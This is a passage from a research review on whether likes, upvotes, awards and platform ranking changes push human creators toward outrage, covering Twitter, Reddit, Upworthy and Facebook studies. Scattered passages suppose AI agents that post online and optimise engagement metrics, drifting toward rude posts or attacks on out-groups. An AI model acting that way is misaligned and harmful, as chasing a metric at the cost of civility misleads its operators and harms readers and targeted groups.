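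Markowitz and Taylor point out that people may post again before they have seen all their upvotes. That would explain why upvotes had no immediate effect, but not why the next post was less hateful. That drop might be regression to the mean. If the most upvoted posts were also their writers' most extreme, the next ones would usually be milder. *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* found that Reddit users often switched between toxic and non-toxic messages, so a single post is a poor guide to how someone usually writes.

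Markowitz and Taylor also describe a study by Yang and colleagues of Gab, a similar platform. The study started from 1,000 hateful or toxic posts and followed more than a million later posts by the same people. The number of likes on the original post did not predict how toxic the author's next post was, or how toxic their posts were over the following three months.

Some of these users may have had little left to learn, because people who join a platform known for tolerating hate may already post as much of it as they want to. Brady and colleagues similarly found weaker effects in extreme networks. How much an AI agent learns from reactions would also depend on how it behaved at the start.

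### Eleven years of tweets from Congress

Politicians have large audiences and strong reasons to want attention, so they might respond to feedback more than ordinary users do. In Frimer and colleagues' data, the average incivility score of tweets by members of Congress rose by 23%, from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019.

Some of that rise came from ruder politicians replacing more polite ones. The data collection may also have contributed, because Twitter supplied at most 3,240 tweets per account, so some tweets were missing from the most active accounts, which tended to be ruder. When the researchers allowed each politician to have their own average level of incivility, the estimated rise fell from 0.33 to 0.23 points a year. The remaining 70% or so of the rise seems to have come from the same people becoming ruder.

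To test whether likes were responsible, Frimer and colleagues used Granger causality analysis, which asks whether one series of numbers improves the forecast of another. They divided each politician's tweets into the last 50 and the next 50, and fitted

$$I_{\text{next}} = a\,I_{\text{last}} + b\,S_{\text{last}} + e.$$

Here $I$ is the average incivility of the 50 tweets, $S$ measures how much more the ruder tweets among the last 50 were liked than the politer ones, and $e$ is error. Suppose a senator was equally rude in March and June, but the ruder tweets got many more likes than the politer ones only in June. If $b$ is positive, the model predicts ruder tweets after June than after March. Frimer and colleagues found that $b$ was clearly positive for both likes and retweets, and got similar results with windows of 30 and 80 tweets.

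This is good evidence that the reward came before the rudeness, but weaker evidence that the reward caused it, because a long political fight could make voters more eager to share attacks and politicians more eager to write them. Tweets addressing or discussing Donald Trump explained part of the rise in rudeness, and the increase was largest among liberal Democrats. Adjusting for the growing reward in likes removed 74% of the rise, and adjusting for retweets removed all of it. But any two things that grew steadily over a decade will seem to explain each other in this kind of analysis.

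Incivility rose in politicians' tweets, but not in congressional floor speeches between 1995 and 2020 or in presidential debates between 1976 and 2016. If politicians were only reacting to angrier times, their speeches should have become ruder too. The difference suggests that something about Twitter mattered, but it might not have been the likes. It is easier to insult someone who isn't in the room, and staff write some of the tweets.

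In a sample of nearly a million tweets from the general US public, incivility also rose by 28% over the same period. The rise in Congress remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but politicians may still have learned from the tone of the people around them as well as from likes.

Individual politicians differed widely. Barack Obama's account stayed at about 13.4 throughout his presidency, while Trump's rose from 18.8 in 2017 to 23.0 in 2019. Both had enormous audiences, so access to feedback isn't enough to make someone ruder. Obama may have had more restraint (a higher $\lambda$).

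European parties also became more negative on Facebook. Across 12 countries, the share of party posts that appealed to negative emotions such as fear and anger rose from 4.7% in the two weeks before the 2014 European Parliament election to 8% before the 2019 election. Attacks on opponents rose from 5% to 7% of posts, dramatised posts from 4.7% to 6%, and populist posts from 4% to 6%.

Parties may have been copying what worked, since posts with negative emotion, drama or populist content got more engagement in 2014 and all three became more common. But attacks on opponents also became more common, though they had brought no clear benefit in 2014. Two snapshots five years apart can't show whether parties were learning from their own results, and Facebook changed its ranking system in 2018. Most posts in both years had none of these features, even though several of these features attracted more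 engagement.

### How soon people post again

Studies that fit learning models to people's posting records most closely match reinforcement learning theory, but they measure only when people post, not what they say. In Lindström and colleagues' study, Instagram users waited about 18%, or eight hours, less between posts when their recent likes were high than when they were low. The same tendency appeared among 2,127 users of three forums where fewer people post for money, with waits 8% shorter on the men's fashion forum, 16% shorter on the women's fashion forum and 18% shorter on the gardening forum.

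They also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes as often as they wanted for 25 minutes and receive likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce, so likes affect the timing of posts, at least over 25 minutes.

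Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, added habit to the picture. In their model, people partly keep to whatever pace they have been posting at, regardless of likes. In outline,

$$\text{expected wait} = w \times \text{habitual wait} + (1-w) \times \text{reward-based wait},$$

where $w$ is the strength of habit. Suppose someone has been posting every two days, and a run of popular posts would lead a pure reward-seeker to post every day. If $w$ is 0.6, this person will wait an average of 1.6 days.

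The researchers compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. They first explored the data from 1,138 users, then published their analysis plan and applied it to the other 1,558. Models that combined habit and reward learning fitted best in both groups and did better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Habit alone couldn't explain why people posted sooner after a tweet that had got more likes than expected. Frequent posters relied more on habit, while younger people and women relied slightly more on likes.

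Turner and colleagues note that their model treats all posts as the same action, so a gardener who responds to likes by posting more pictures of roses looks the same as a commentator who responds by posting more insults. The results do bear on the number of rounds of learning in a week, since the number of posts rises by about 22% if the average wait between them falls by 18%.

Even this may not carry over to AI agents. If an operator schedules an agent to post every hour, it will do so whatever reactions it gets. Habit in what people write, if it exists, would be more relevant because it would slow drift in content. An operator could give an agent something similar by showing it many of its old posts as examples to follow, or could choose not to.

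### Audience capture on YouTube

People often call a YouTube creator's drift toward the audience's views "audience capture". *Audience Capture*, by Jurg, Tuters and colleagues, sets out to study how viewers shape creators' political identity, reversing the usual question of how influencers shape their viewers. *The YouTube Apparatus* argues that radicalization on the platform is best understood as audiences and creators radicalizing each other through unusually fast feedback. It also uses fifteen years of data to argue that some types of producer respond to this feedback more than others. Independent YouTubers, who build a close personal relationship with their viewers, might be more exposed to the feedback than channels owned by a media company.

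To show that a channel followed its audience, researchers need to know which changed first. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, tried to work this out from a year of YouTube viewing records from a panel of Americans. They surveyed the panel at the start and end of the year about willingness to support violent or illegal action for a political cause. They then compared 52 people whose willingness had risen sharply with 286 whose willingness had stayed about the same.

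The 34 channels that the first group watched unusually intensively used 40% more angry language than the channels it watched less. That difference alone is weak evidence of capture, because 70% of them were news channels, compared with 34% of the others, and news uses angrier language than celebrity interviews.

Chandio and Nithyanand then ran a Granger analysis on daily averages. Among the people who became more extreme, anger in their new videos and anger in what they watched each predicted the other within three days. For language about power and out-groups, their new videos changed first and their viewing followed. Among the people whose views were stable, what they watched predicted negative tone and out-group language in their later videos, but not anger.

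There is some evidence of audience capture for anger, but it is weak. Only six of the researchers' 24 tests were statistically significant. For each test, they reported the time lag that gave the strongest result, which makes chance findings more likely. They also used only 52 viewers to represent the audiences of 34 channels, including CNN and Fox News. Both what the channels produced and what the viewers watched were angriest around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in US inflation. If channels and viewers react to the same news at slightly different speeds, each can seem to be following the other.

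Unlike Brady and colleagues' Twitter research, none of this work tracks a creator's own metrics and what they posted next. An AI agent would be easier to study this way because its operator could record every count it read and every draft it wrote.

### Toxicity before likes

If likes steadily pushed most people toward hostility, online conversations should be much more hostile now than before likes existed. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, compared about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. They counted a comment as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges below cover the different topics they collected from each platform.

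| Platform | Years covered | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Usenet, a network of discussion groups with no like button, was about as toxic as Twitter is now. Avalle and colleagues found other patterns that hardly varied between platforms. Longer conversations were more toxic on almost all of them, but toxicity didn't generally increase as a conversation went on, and people were no quicker to leave toxic conversations than civil ones. The researchers conclude that much of the hostility comes from how people behave, whatever the platform.

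The comparison has some weaknesses. Usenet was largely unmoderated, while Facebook and Twitter remove some of the worst comments, so users today could be more hostile even if the percentages are similar. Commenters also aren't necessarily creators trying to build an audience. And a stable average can hide changes in individuals like those Blumer and Kleinberg found on Reddit.

Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a strong, general push toward hostility. They fit better with an effect that is small for most people, as in Brady and colleagues' study, or a larger one among people with big audiences and much to gain from attention. An AI agent whose operator wants it to grow an account as fast as possible would be more like the second group.

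## Experiments that varied the feedback people received

Old posts can't show whether likes cause outrage. Researchers can test this by deciding at random who gets rewarded for what.

### Choosing tweets to win likes

Brady and colleagues followed their Twitter research with two experiments of this kind, each with 120 people. All participants were liberals, because the tweets in the study took liberal positions. The researchers told them they had joined a new network on a simulated version of Twitter and asked them to learn what its members liked.

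Participants first scrolled through 12 real tweets about Donald Trump's first impeachment, public health insurance, immigration and a climate protest movement. One randomly chosen group saw nine outraged tweets with about 250 likes each and three calm ones with about 25. The other group saw only calm tweets, so the two groups began with different ideas of what was normal in their network.

Participants then made 30 choices. Each time, they saw an outraged tweet and a neutral tweet on the same topic, picked one to retweet, and immediately saw how many likes it got. The likes supposedly came from earlier participants, but the researchers had set them in advance. More likes could earn a participant a bonus.

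In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average in both groups. An outraged tweet got around 250 likes about 80% of the time and around 25 otherwise, so participants couldn't work out the pattern from one or two results. The second experiment was the same except that the group who had seen only calm tweets got more likes for neutral tweets.

| Experiment | Tweets seen at the start | Tweets that got more likes | Chose outrage first time | Chose outrage 30th time |
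|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mostly outraged | Outraged | 83% | 94% |
| First | All calm | Outraged | 37% | 90% |
| Second | Mostly outraged | Outraged | 84% | 93% |
| Second | All calm | Neutral | 39% | 11% |

These percentages are converted from the odds ratios that Brady and colleagues reported. The last column is approximate because it is based on the assumption that the odds changed at a steady rate.

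People who had seen only calm tweets learned quickly when likes favoured outrage. Their odds of choosing the outraged tweet rose by 10% with each choice, so a typical participant would have been as likely to choose outrage as not by about the seventh choice. Those who had seen an outraged network mostly chose outrage from the start, and their odds rose by only about 4% per choice.

This matches the weaker effect of likes in ideologically extreme networks on Twitter. In the experiment, though, people saw a randomly assigned network, so what they saw must have caused the difference.

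The last row of the table shows that likes could also make people calmer. When neutral tweets got more likes, participants increasingly chose neutral tweets, so those in the other groups were following the likes and not just warming to outrage as the session went on.

The changes were far larger than those on the real Twitter, which isn't surprising. Participants had instructions and a financial incentive to learn what was popular on the network, and none of their friends or employers would see the result. They were also choosing between tweets written by strangers, so picking an outraged tweet took no more effort or conviction than picking a calm one.

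These conditions make the experiment a poor guide to how fast most people change, but they are much closer to those of an AI agent prompted to raise its score.

### Awards and upvotes on Reddit

Giving real people extra likes for outrage could make them angrier, and Brady and colleagues warn that doing this on a working platform would raise ethical problems. Researchers have mostly rewarded ordinary posts instead. For *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), Burtch, He and colleagues bought Reddit Gold, an award users could pay to attach to a post they liked, and gave it anonymously to about 900 randomly chosen posts over two months.

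Award winners were 6.6% more likely to post again than similar users without an award, and their posts were 95.3% longer on average. Their new posts were also less novel and more similar to the one that had won. The winning posts were chosen at random, so their quality can't explain this. People seem to have taken the award as a sign that they should write more posts like the one that won.

The 2022 journal version, *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content*, reports that awards affected newer members most. Newcomers' posts were already more novel than other members', so the community still got a larger number of fairly novel posts, even though the winners repeated themselves more.

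This experiment is the closest that field research has come to measuring $h$, the share of a success that carries over into later posts. Some did carry over, whatever the successful post was about. The same process could plausibly lead someone whose rant was popular to write more rants. But the researchers compared the text of posts, not their tone, so if someone won an award for a furious post about landlords and then wrote a calm one about landlords, the two would still look similar.

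A newer experiment found much less. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit awards to fairly inexperienced users from accounts that appeared to belong to either a person or a bot. Each award came with a message that either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The 2,442 observations included a group that got nothing.

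If praise works as a reward for the quality it names, people praised for empathy should start to write more emotionally. Oda and colleagues found no sign of this over the next 12 hours, and people didn't post more either. Those who won a bot's lottery posted less than people who got no award, but the researchers didn't correct for their many comparisons, so this could be chance.

The two experiments may be compatible. Burtch and colleagues found an effect on whether people's later posts resembled the one that had won an award, which Oda and colleagues didn't check. Only 545 users wrote enough, both before and after, for Oda and colleagues to analyze their language. That left 50 to 68 in each group, so the analysis could easily have missed a small change. Reddit had also scrapped and rebuilt its award system between the two studies, and Oda and colleagues suggest that recipients may have read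 a signed award as an invitation to chat.

Awards are rare on Reddit, but upvotes are everyday feedback. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025) studied upvotes in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work* using a quasi-experiment, in which researchers compare people who got the feedback with similar people who didn't, without assigning the feedback themselves. They matched people whose post had scored in the top quarter for its community that month with people in the same community whose post had scored in the bottom half. They based the matches on how often people posted, how well their earlier posts had scored, how often moderators had removed their posts, the age of their accounts, and common phrases in the post. Then they compared how each group changed from the two weeks before the post to the two weeks after.

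The researchers estimated that after a highly upvoted post, authors' later posts scored 57% higher than they otherwise would have. These authors also posted 2.24% more often, and moderators removed their posts 2.58% less often.

The 57% is probably an overestimate of how much people learned. The study only included authors who had not had a top-quarter post in the previous two weeks. Some of those who then had one were probably good writers whose scores had been temporarily low and would have recovered anyway. Matching people on their recent scores can't fully correct for this, because those are the scores that were temporarily low.

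Upvotes hardly affected what people wrote about. They made later posts 0.34% more different from the successful post, which is the opposite of what Burtch and colleagues found. Newcomers stayed closer to their successful post than established users did. After a post received gold, the change in content was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fall in removals is more informative about outrage. Moderators removed slightly less after a popular post, and the fall was largest among newcomers. If likes pushed people toward hostility regardless of what the audience approved of, removals would probably have risen. In communities whose members upvote posts that follow the rules, people may be learning the rules from upvotes. However, Lambert and colleagues did not judge whether the popular posts deserved their popularity. In a community that enjoys insults, people could learn the same way to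 insult each other, and moderators who share the community's tastes might leave the insults up.

These results suggest that likes don't inherently favor one kind of post. An AI agent that learns from them could write angrier, calmer or more repetitive posts, depending on what its readers reward.

### What readers click when only the headline changes

To estimate $r$, how strongly engagement rewards outrage, researchers would ideally assign readers at random to different versions of the same post. The website Upworthy, famous for headlines designed to go viral, did almost exactly this from 2013 to 2015 by randomly showing visitors different headlines for the same story. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines, and the most promising few went into a test, which made the process a manual form of best-of-n selection.

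*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, which compared 53,699 headlines and drew 2.8 million clicks. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

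For every 100,000 views, one negative word in a headline would raise clicks from 1,390 to about 1,420. A headline one standard deviation more negative than average had 1.5% higher odds of a click.

To compare this with the correlation of 0.2 in the earlier best-of-n example, one also needs to know how much click rates vary between headlines for the same story. In three of the four tests that Robertson and colleagues print as examples, the standard deviation was roughly 20% of the average. If that is typical, the correlation between negativity and clicks is about

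$$\frac{\log 1.015}{\log 1.2} \approx 0.08,$$

less than half the value in the example. Choosing the best of 10 drafts would then make headlines about 0.12 standard deviations more negative, rather than 0.31. With four drafts, close to the average number in an Upworthy test, the rise would be only about 0.08.

The results for outrage, as distinct from negativity in general, are mixed. Words related to anger had no clear effect on clicks. Words related to sadness raised clicks slightly, and words related to fear lowered them. Moral language lowered clicks more than negative language raised them. A headline with one standard deviation more moral words had about 2.4% lower odds of a click. Negative words also raised clicks less in headlines that contained moral words. Since moral outrage combines anger with moral judgement, these results suggest that it would not attract clicks. But in an exploratory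 analysis, headlines that scored high on "outrage", measured as a blend of two basic emotions, got more clicks.

One reason for the confusion may be that a count of angry words doesn't show who the anger is aimed at. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examined the targets of negativity in 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negativity about a group that readers didn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own group.

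If click rates again vary by about 20%, a headline that attacked another group would beat an otherwise similar one about 70% of the time. A headline one standard deviation more negative than the alternative would win only about 52% of the time. An agent that tests its drafts on readers might therefore learn to attack other groups well before it learned to write more negative headlines.

Even 14% is much less than the 67% effect that Rathje and colleagues found for shares on Twitter and Facebook. The gap could be because Rathje and colleagues compared different accounts, or because people share for different reasons than they click. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private, while sharing shows other people which side you are on. Anger may be more useful for showing your side than for deciding what to read. If so, an agent that learns from shares would produce angrier content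 than one that learns from clicks.

The Upworthy results have held up well to checking. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that about 22% of the tests probably hadn't assigned headlines at random. The likely cause was a fault that showed everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. When Robertson and colleagues left those tests out, their results were nearly identical. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used AI models to judge the meaning of each headline instead of counting words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer.

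Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random, but its editors chose the words. In one test, four headlines for a story about cannabis had click rates from 0.58% to 0.94% and shared very few words. Such a test shows which headline worked better, but not whether a particular word was the reason, and better randomisation wouldn't fix this. If editors tended to put more vivid details into negative headlines, some of the extra clicks attributed to negativity would be due to those details.

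### When attention and approval diverge

A reader who clicks on an angry headline may think less of whoever wrote it. Matthew Feinberg and Jeremy Frimer tested whether incivility makes people more interested in a politician. As Feinberg describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they scored the incivility of thousands of tweets by Donald Trump and Joe Biden and compared each day's score with the number of followers gained the next day. Both men gained fewer followers after their ruder days.

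That could have had other causes, since politicians may be rudest during weeks that are going badly for them. Manis (2023), in *Study suggests politicians' incivility on social media tends to backfire*, notes that some people may also have decided whether to follow before they saw the tweets. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,479 people, in which some read rude tweets by members of Congress and others read the same tweets edited to be polite. Those who read the rude versions were less interested in hearing more from the politician, even one from their own party.

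Another experiment, with 604 people, helps explain why. Participants read a speech by an invented politician, in either a civil version or one full of name-calling. They found the rude version more attention-grabbing, which made them more interested in the politician. But they also found it more immoral, which put them off, and this second effect was stronger. Republicans were more tolerant of rude Republicans than Democrats were of rude Democrats.

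Engagement metrics can easily record that people noticed a post but miss whether they approved of it, since people can click on posts they don't approve of. On a platform without downvotes, people who find a post distasteful may just scroll past, which makes them indistinguishable in the counts from people who were bored.

Suppose 10,000 people see a calm post, which gets 50 shares and 20 new followers. Another 10,000 see a rude post, which gets 100 shares and 12 new followers. An agent that tries to maximise shares will learn to write rude posts, while one that tries to maximise new followers will learn to write calm ones, even though both have the same readers. The choice of metric can therefore determine the direction of the drift as well as its speed.

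This might also explain why politicians stay rude if rudeness reduces interest in them. Twitter immediately shows them how often each tweet is shared, but not how many more people would have followed them had they been nicer. Feinberg and Frimer suggest other possible reasons, namely that an insult may be worth the loss if it damages an opponent more, or if it puts people off politics and keeps hostile voters at home.

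The experiments measured what people said they wanted to hear, but people sometimes click on things they say they dislike. Participants also had not necessarily chosen to follow the politicians behind the tweets and the speech. A politician's most loyal followers might react differently, and their likes often arrive first.

### Predicting years from a single session

None of these experiments rewarded outrage for longer than one sitting. The Reddit studies followed people for longer but rewarded all sorts of posts. In Lambert and colleagues' data, the effects of receiving gold had almost disappeared after two weeks. The effects of a highly upvoted post on later scores and posting rates stopped growing within about five days but were still clearly present after 14 days. The researchers suggest that later successes may have acted as new rewards and kept the effect going. It is unknown whether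 that would continue for months.

Extrapolating the results of Brady and colleagues' experiments over years would be particularly unsafe, because participants could only choose from the tweets they were shown. Once someone picks the outraged tweet nine times out of ten, they have almost nothing left to learn, and the change levels off. People who write their own posts can keep making each one a little angrier than the last successful one. The experiments measured how quickly people learn what an audience likes, but did not measure how far a writer will go once they know.

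The imaginary audience also never got tired of what it was shown, but real audiences may. Upworthy's later stories got far fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style worked best while it was new. The decline shows that a reward measured in one month may be smaller two years later, though it doesn't show that negative words in particular had stopped working.

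Friends and employers restrain human creators, but they may take a year to react. A 30-choice experiment leaves out this restraint, so it could overestimate how angry people eventually become. The omission matters less for an AI agent that has no friends or employer.

Brady and colleagues suggest recruiting social media users who agree to have their feedback altered, then assigning the changes at random. To measure drift, such a study would have to run for months on people's own posts, and the volunteers would have to accept that it might make them angrier.

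## Cases where platforms and newsrooms changed what they reward

Companies sometimes change what they reward and keep the change in place for years, which no researcher could do. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment and compare what creators posted before and after it. The comparison is convincing if creators changed soon after the reward did, if similar creators whose reward stayed the same didn't change, and if nothing else happened at the time that could explain the difference. Facebook's 2018 change, the most famous case, lacks a good comparison group because it affected almost everyone who posted there.

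### Facebook decides to reward conversation

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that people were likely to discuss with their friends. Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, warned in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that publishers and businesses would lose readers, especially those whose posts people rarely commented on or reacted to. Facebook said it wanted people to spend less time passively watching videos and more time interacting.

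Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in engagement. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares all fell during 2017. In response, the company introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions", which gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

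Without the multipliers, a dog photo that gets 1,000 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 1,600 points. An attack on a rival party that gets 300 likes, 100 angry reactions and 100 significant comments would earn 3,800, even if most of the commenters objected to it.

By August 2018, Facebook's tests showed that the News Feed change had slowed the decline in comments, though people spent less time on the site. Comments' share of engagement with a top post rose from 3.36% in January 2016 to 11% after the change, according to figures from the tracking company NewsWhip in Nieman Lab's *Two months post-News Feed tweak, real news is not drowning* (2018).

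### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that divisive posts were spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles about animals and self-care were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

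Political parties gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts, which Hagey and Horwitz quote from an internal report of April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but ultimately "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

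These creators noticed a new reward, disliked what it favoured and changed their work to earn it anyway. In the earlier formula's terms, they had some restraint ($\lambda$), but not enough to outweigh the reward for outrage ($r$). They may also have changed before seeing any new feedback, since Facebook had publicly announced what it would reward. An AI agent could also adapt before getting feedback if its operator put the announcement in its prompt.

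Their testimony has weaknesses. A party that wants to attack its opponents has good reason to blame the algorithm, and so did BuzzFeed, whose traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Provocative content didn't guarantee success, since the right-wing site Breitbart, which published plenty of it, lost 46% of its traffic over the same period. Outsiders can also misread the leaked documents because of the way staff posted internally, as a former Facebook employee who worked on harmful content explains in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*.

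Facebook may have had better evidence about readers than about creators. Gizmodo's directory of the documents lists one about a 2018 ranking "holdout", which usually means users kept on an older system for comparison. Comparing these users with others could show how the change affected readers, but publishers post the same articles for both groups. To learn how the change affected what publishers wrote, Facebook would have had to keep rewarding some publishers under the old system.

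### What outside researchers could confirm

Poland is the best place to check the parties' account because an outside analytics company, Sotrender, had data on their posts. Dominik Batorski, one of its founders, found that negative posts became more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021).

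The parties responded differently. Civic Platform's posts had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the conflict between the parties took place elsewhere. It therefore supports the claim that Facebook's reward changed, but not that Polish parties in general became more negative because of it. The 12-country study doesn't establish that effect either, since the increase in negative posts it found could have begun before 2018.

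In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in 15 months, according to a security firm that Hagey and Horwitz cite. But that period began before the ranking change, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so the clashes could also explain the rise.

In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) tracked over a thousand local party pages in the United States and found that reactions to Republican pages jumped near the end of 2018. In the first half of 2019, people shared local Republican parties' posts nearly 1.7 million times, about twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more. Nothing similar happened on Twitter, so a general surge of Republican enthusiasm is a less likely explanation.

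But the jump came several months after Facebook announced the new ranking and around the midterm elections. Reuning acknowledged that the researchers couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the explanation "implausible" because the change had reduced the reach of public pages. The study measured the engagement the parties received, so it can't show whether they started to post differently.

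*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why rewarding comments might favour extreme content. People with strong political views, on both left and right, comment much more than moderates do, so giving comments more weight gives these people more influence. They also tend to read more partisan news and, especially on the right, less reliable news. A ranking system can raise $r$ in this way even if nobody's tastes change.

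Their data on clicks, shares and comments fit this explanation only in part. After engagement began to rise in 2018, the gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened moderately, and low-quality news sources got a larger share of clicks. Both trends then gradually reversed. In early 2020, Facebook apparently gave reshares less weight, and engagement fell. But the gap and the share of low-quality news rose even more sharply than in 2018, though the pandemic began at about the same time. News consumption can evidently become more partisan whether engagement rises or falls.

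### Harmless posts disappear

Some of what looked like creators turning to politics may have been a fall in non-political posts. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected 193 million posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. They used trends from before the 2018 change to predict what would have happened without it. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than predicted, but the number of political posts had changed by less than 1%.

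The political share could rise only because there were fewer non-political posts. If politics made up 18% of posts beforehand, its average over the decade, the number of non-political posts must have fallen by about 16%. The data include posts whether or not anyone saw them, so pages must have posted less non-political material or stopped posting. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but that would not have reduced the number of posts in the data.

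Some publishers did disappear. LittleThings, a site known for uplifting stories, closed after the change cut its unpaid reach on Facebook by 75%, according to Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook*. Interactions with other viral publishers, such as Bored Panda and ViralNova, also fell steeply. These sites had grown by making cheerful, shareable posts when Facebook rewarded them, so metrics had encouraged a good deal of harmless content.

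The 15.5% is only a rough estimate. The method compares Facebook with a forecast of itself, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of other events in 2018. When Zaman and colleagues applied it to an earlier change in June 2016, they estimated that the change increased political posts by 4.2% in the first year. Donald Trump's election campaign and first months in office surely produced some of that increase.

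By early 2019, "angry" was the most common emoji reaction to political content on Facebook, and abortion, religion and guns were prominent topics, according to NewsWhip data in Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019). The article notes that this content might have risen without the algorithm's help. The outside evidence makes it likely that Facebook increased the reward for divisive posts, but the evidence that individual creators responded by posting more outrage comes mainly from what they told Facebook.

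### An angry reaction loses its value

Facebook later reversed part of the change. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the leaked documents to trace the value of emoji reactions in the ranking formula.

| Date | Like | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

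Facebook had assumed that an emoji reaction showed stronger interest than a like. In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation or toxic content. Staff proposed cutting the weight of angry reactions that year, but the company twice decided against it. It cut the weight after further research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

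Until then, an "angry" reaction could discourage the author while helping the post spread. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had suggested that users click "angry" to show they disliked something. A person can see that an angry face may be a complaint, but an AI agent that reads only the total number of reactions would count it as a success.

When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in its ranking to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is good evidence that a platform can reduce the reach of some harmful posts with little loss of activity. But the ranking change alone could explain the improvement, so we can't conclude that anyone wrote calmer posts.

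Creators also had only a small incentive to change. Angry reactions were rare, with 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. In the earlier example, most of the points for the attack on the rival party came from comments, so removing the value of angry reactions lowers its score only from 3,800 to 3,300, still about twice the dog photo's score. A year later, the head of social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party told the Washington Post that the party had not noticed much of an effect.

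Changing how Facebook rewarded reshares and comments would have affected the incentive more. Its formula boosted posts that it predicted would draw reshares and comments as they spread from person to person. In spring 2020, the company removed this boost for civic and health posts after tests suggested that this reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change widely if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook announced wider tests for political posts in August 2021.

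Facebook also made political content and news in general less prominent. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years. Reactions to 21 other pages rose, so a general decline in Facebook use is unlikely to explain the drop. Yet in Zaman and colleagues' data, which run to mid-2023, the number of political posts fell by only about 0.5% after the February 2021 change.

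The two studies cover different pages, but together they suggest that some creators keep posting similar things after losing most of their reward. News organisations write their articles whether or not they share them on Facebook, and sharing them takes little effort. An AI agent whose operator pays almost nothing per post might be just as slow to stop.

### When bloggers and YouTubers share the advertising money

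Payment is a more concrete reward than likes, and it often goes to only some creators, which gives researchers a comparison group. In September 2007, a major Chinese web portal began offering bloggers half of the ad revenue from their blogs. *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* (Sun and Zhu, 2013) analysed 4.4 million posts by bloggers who did and didn't take part.

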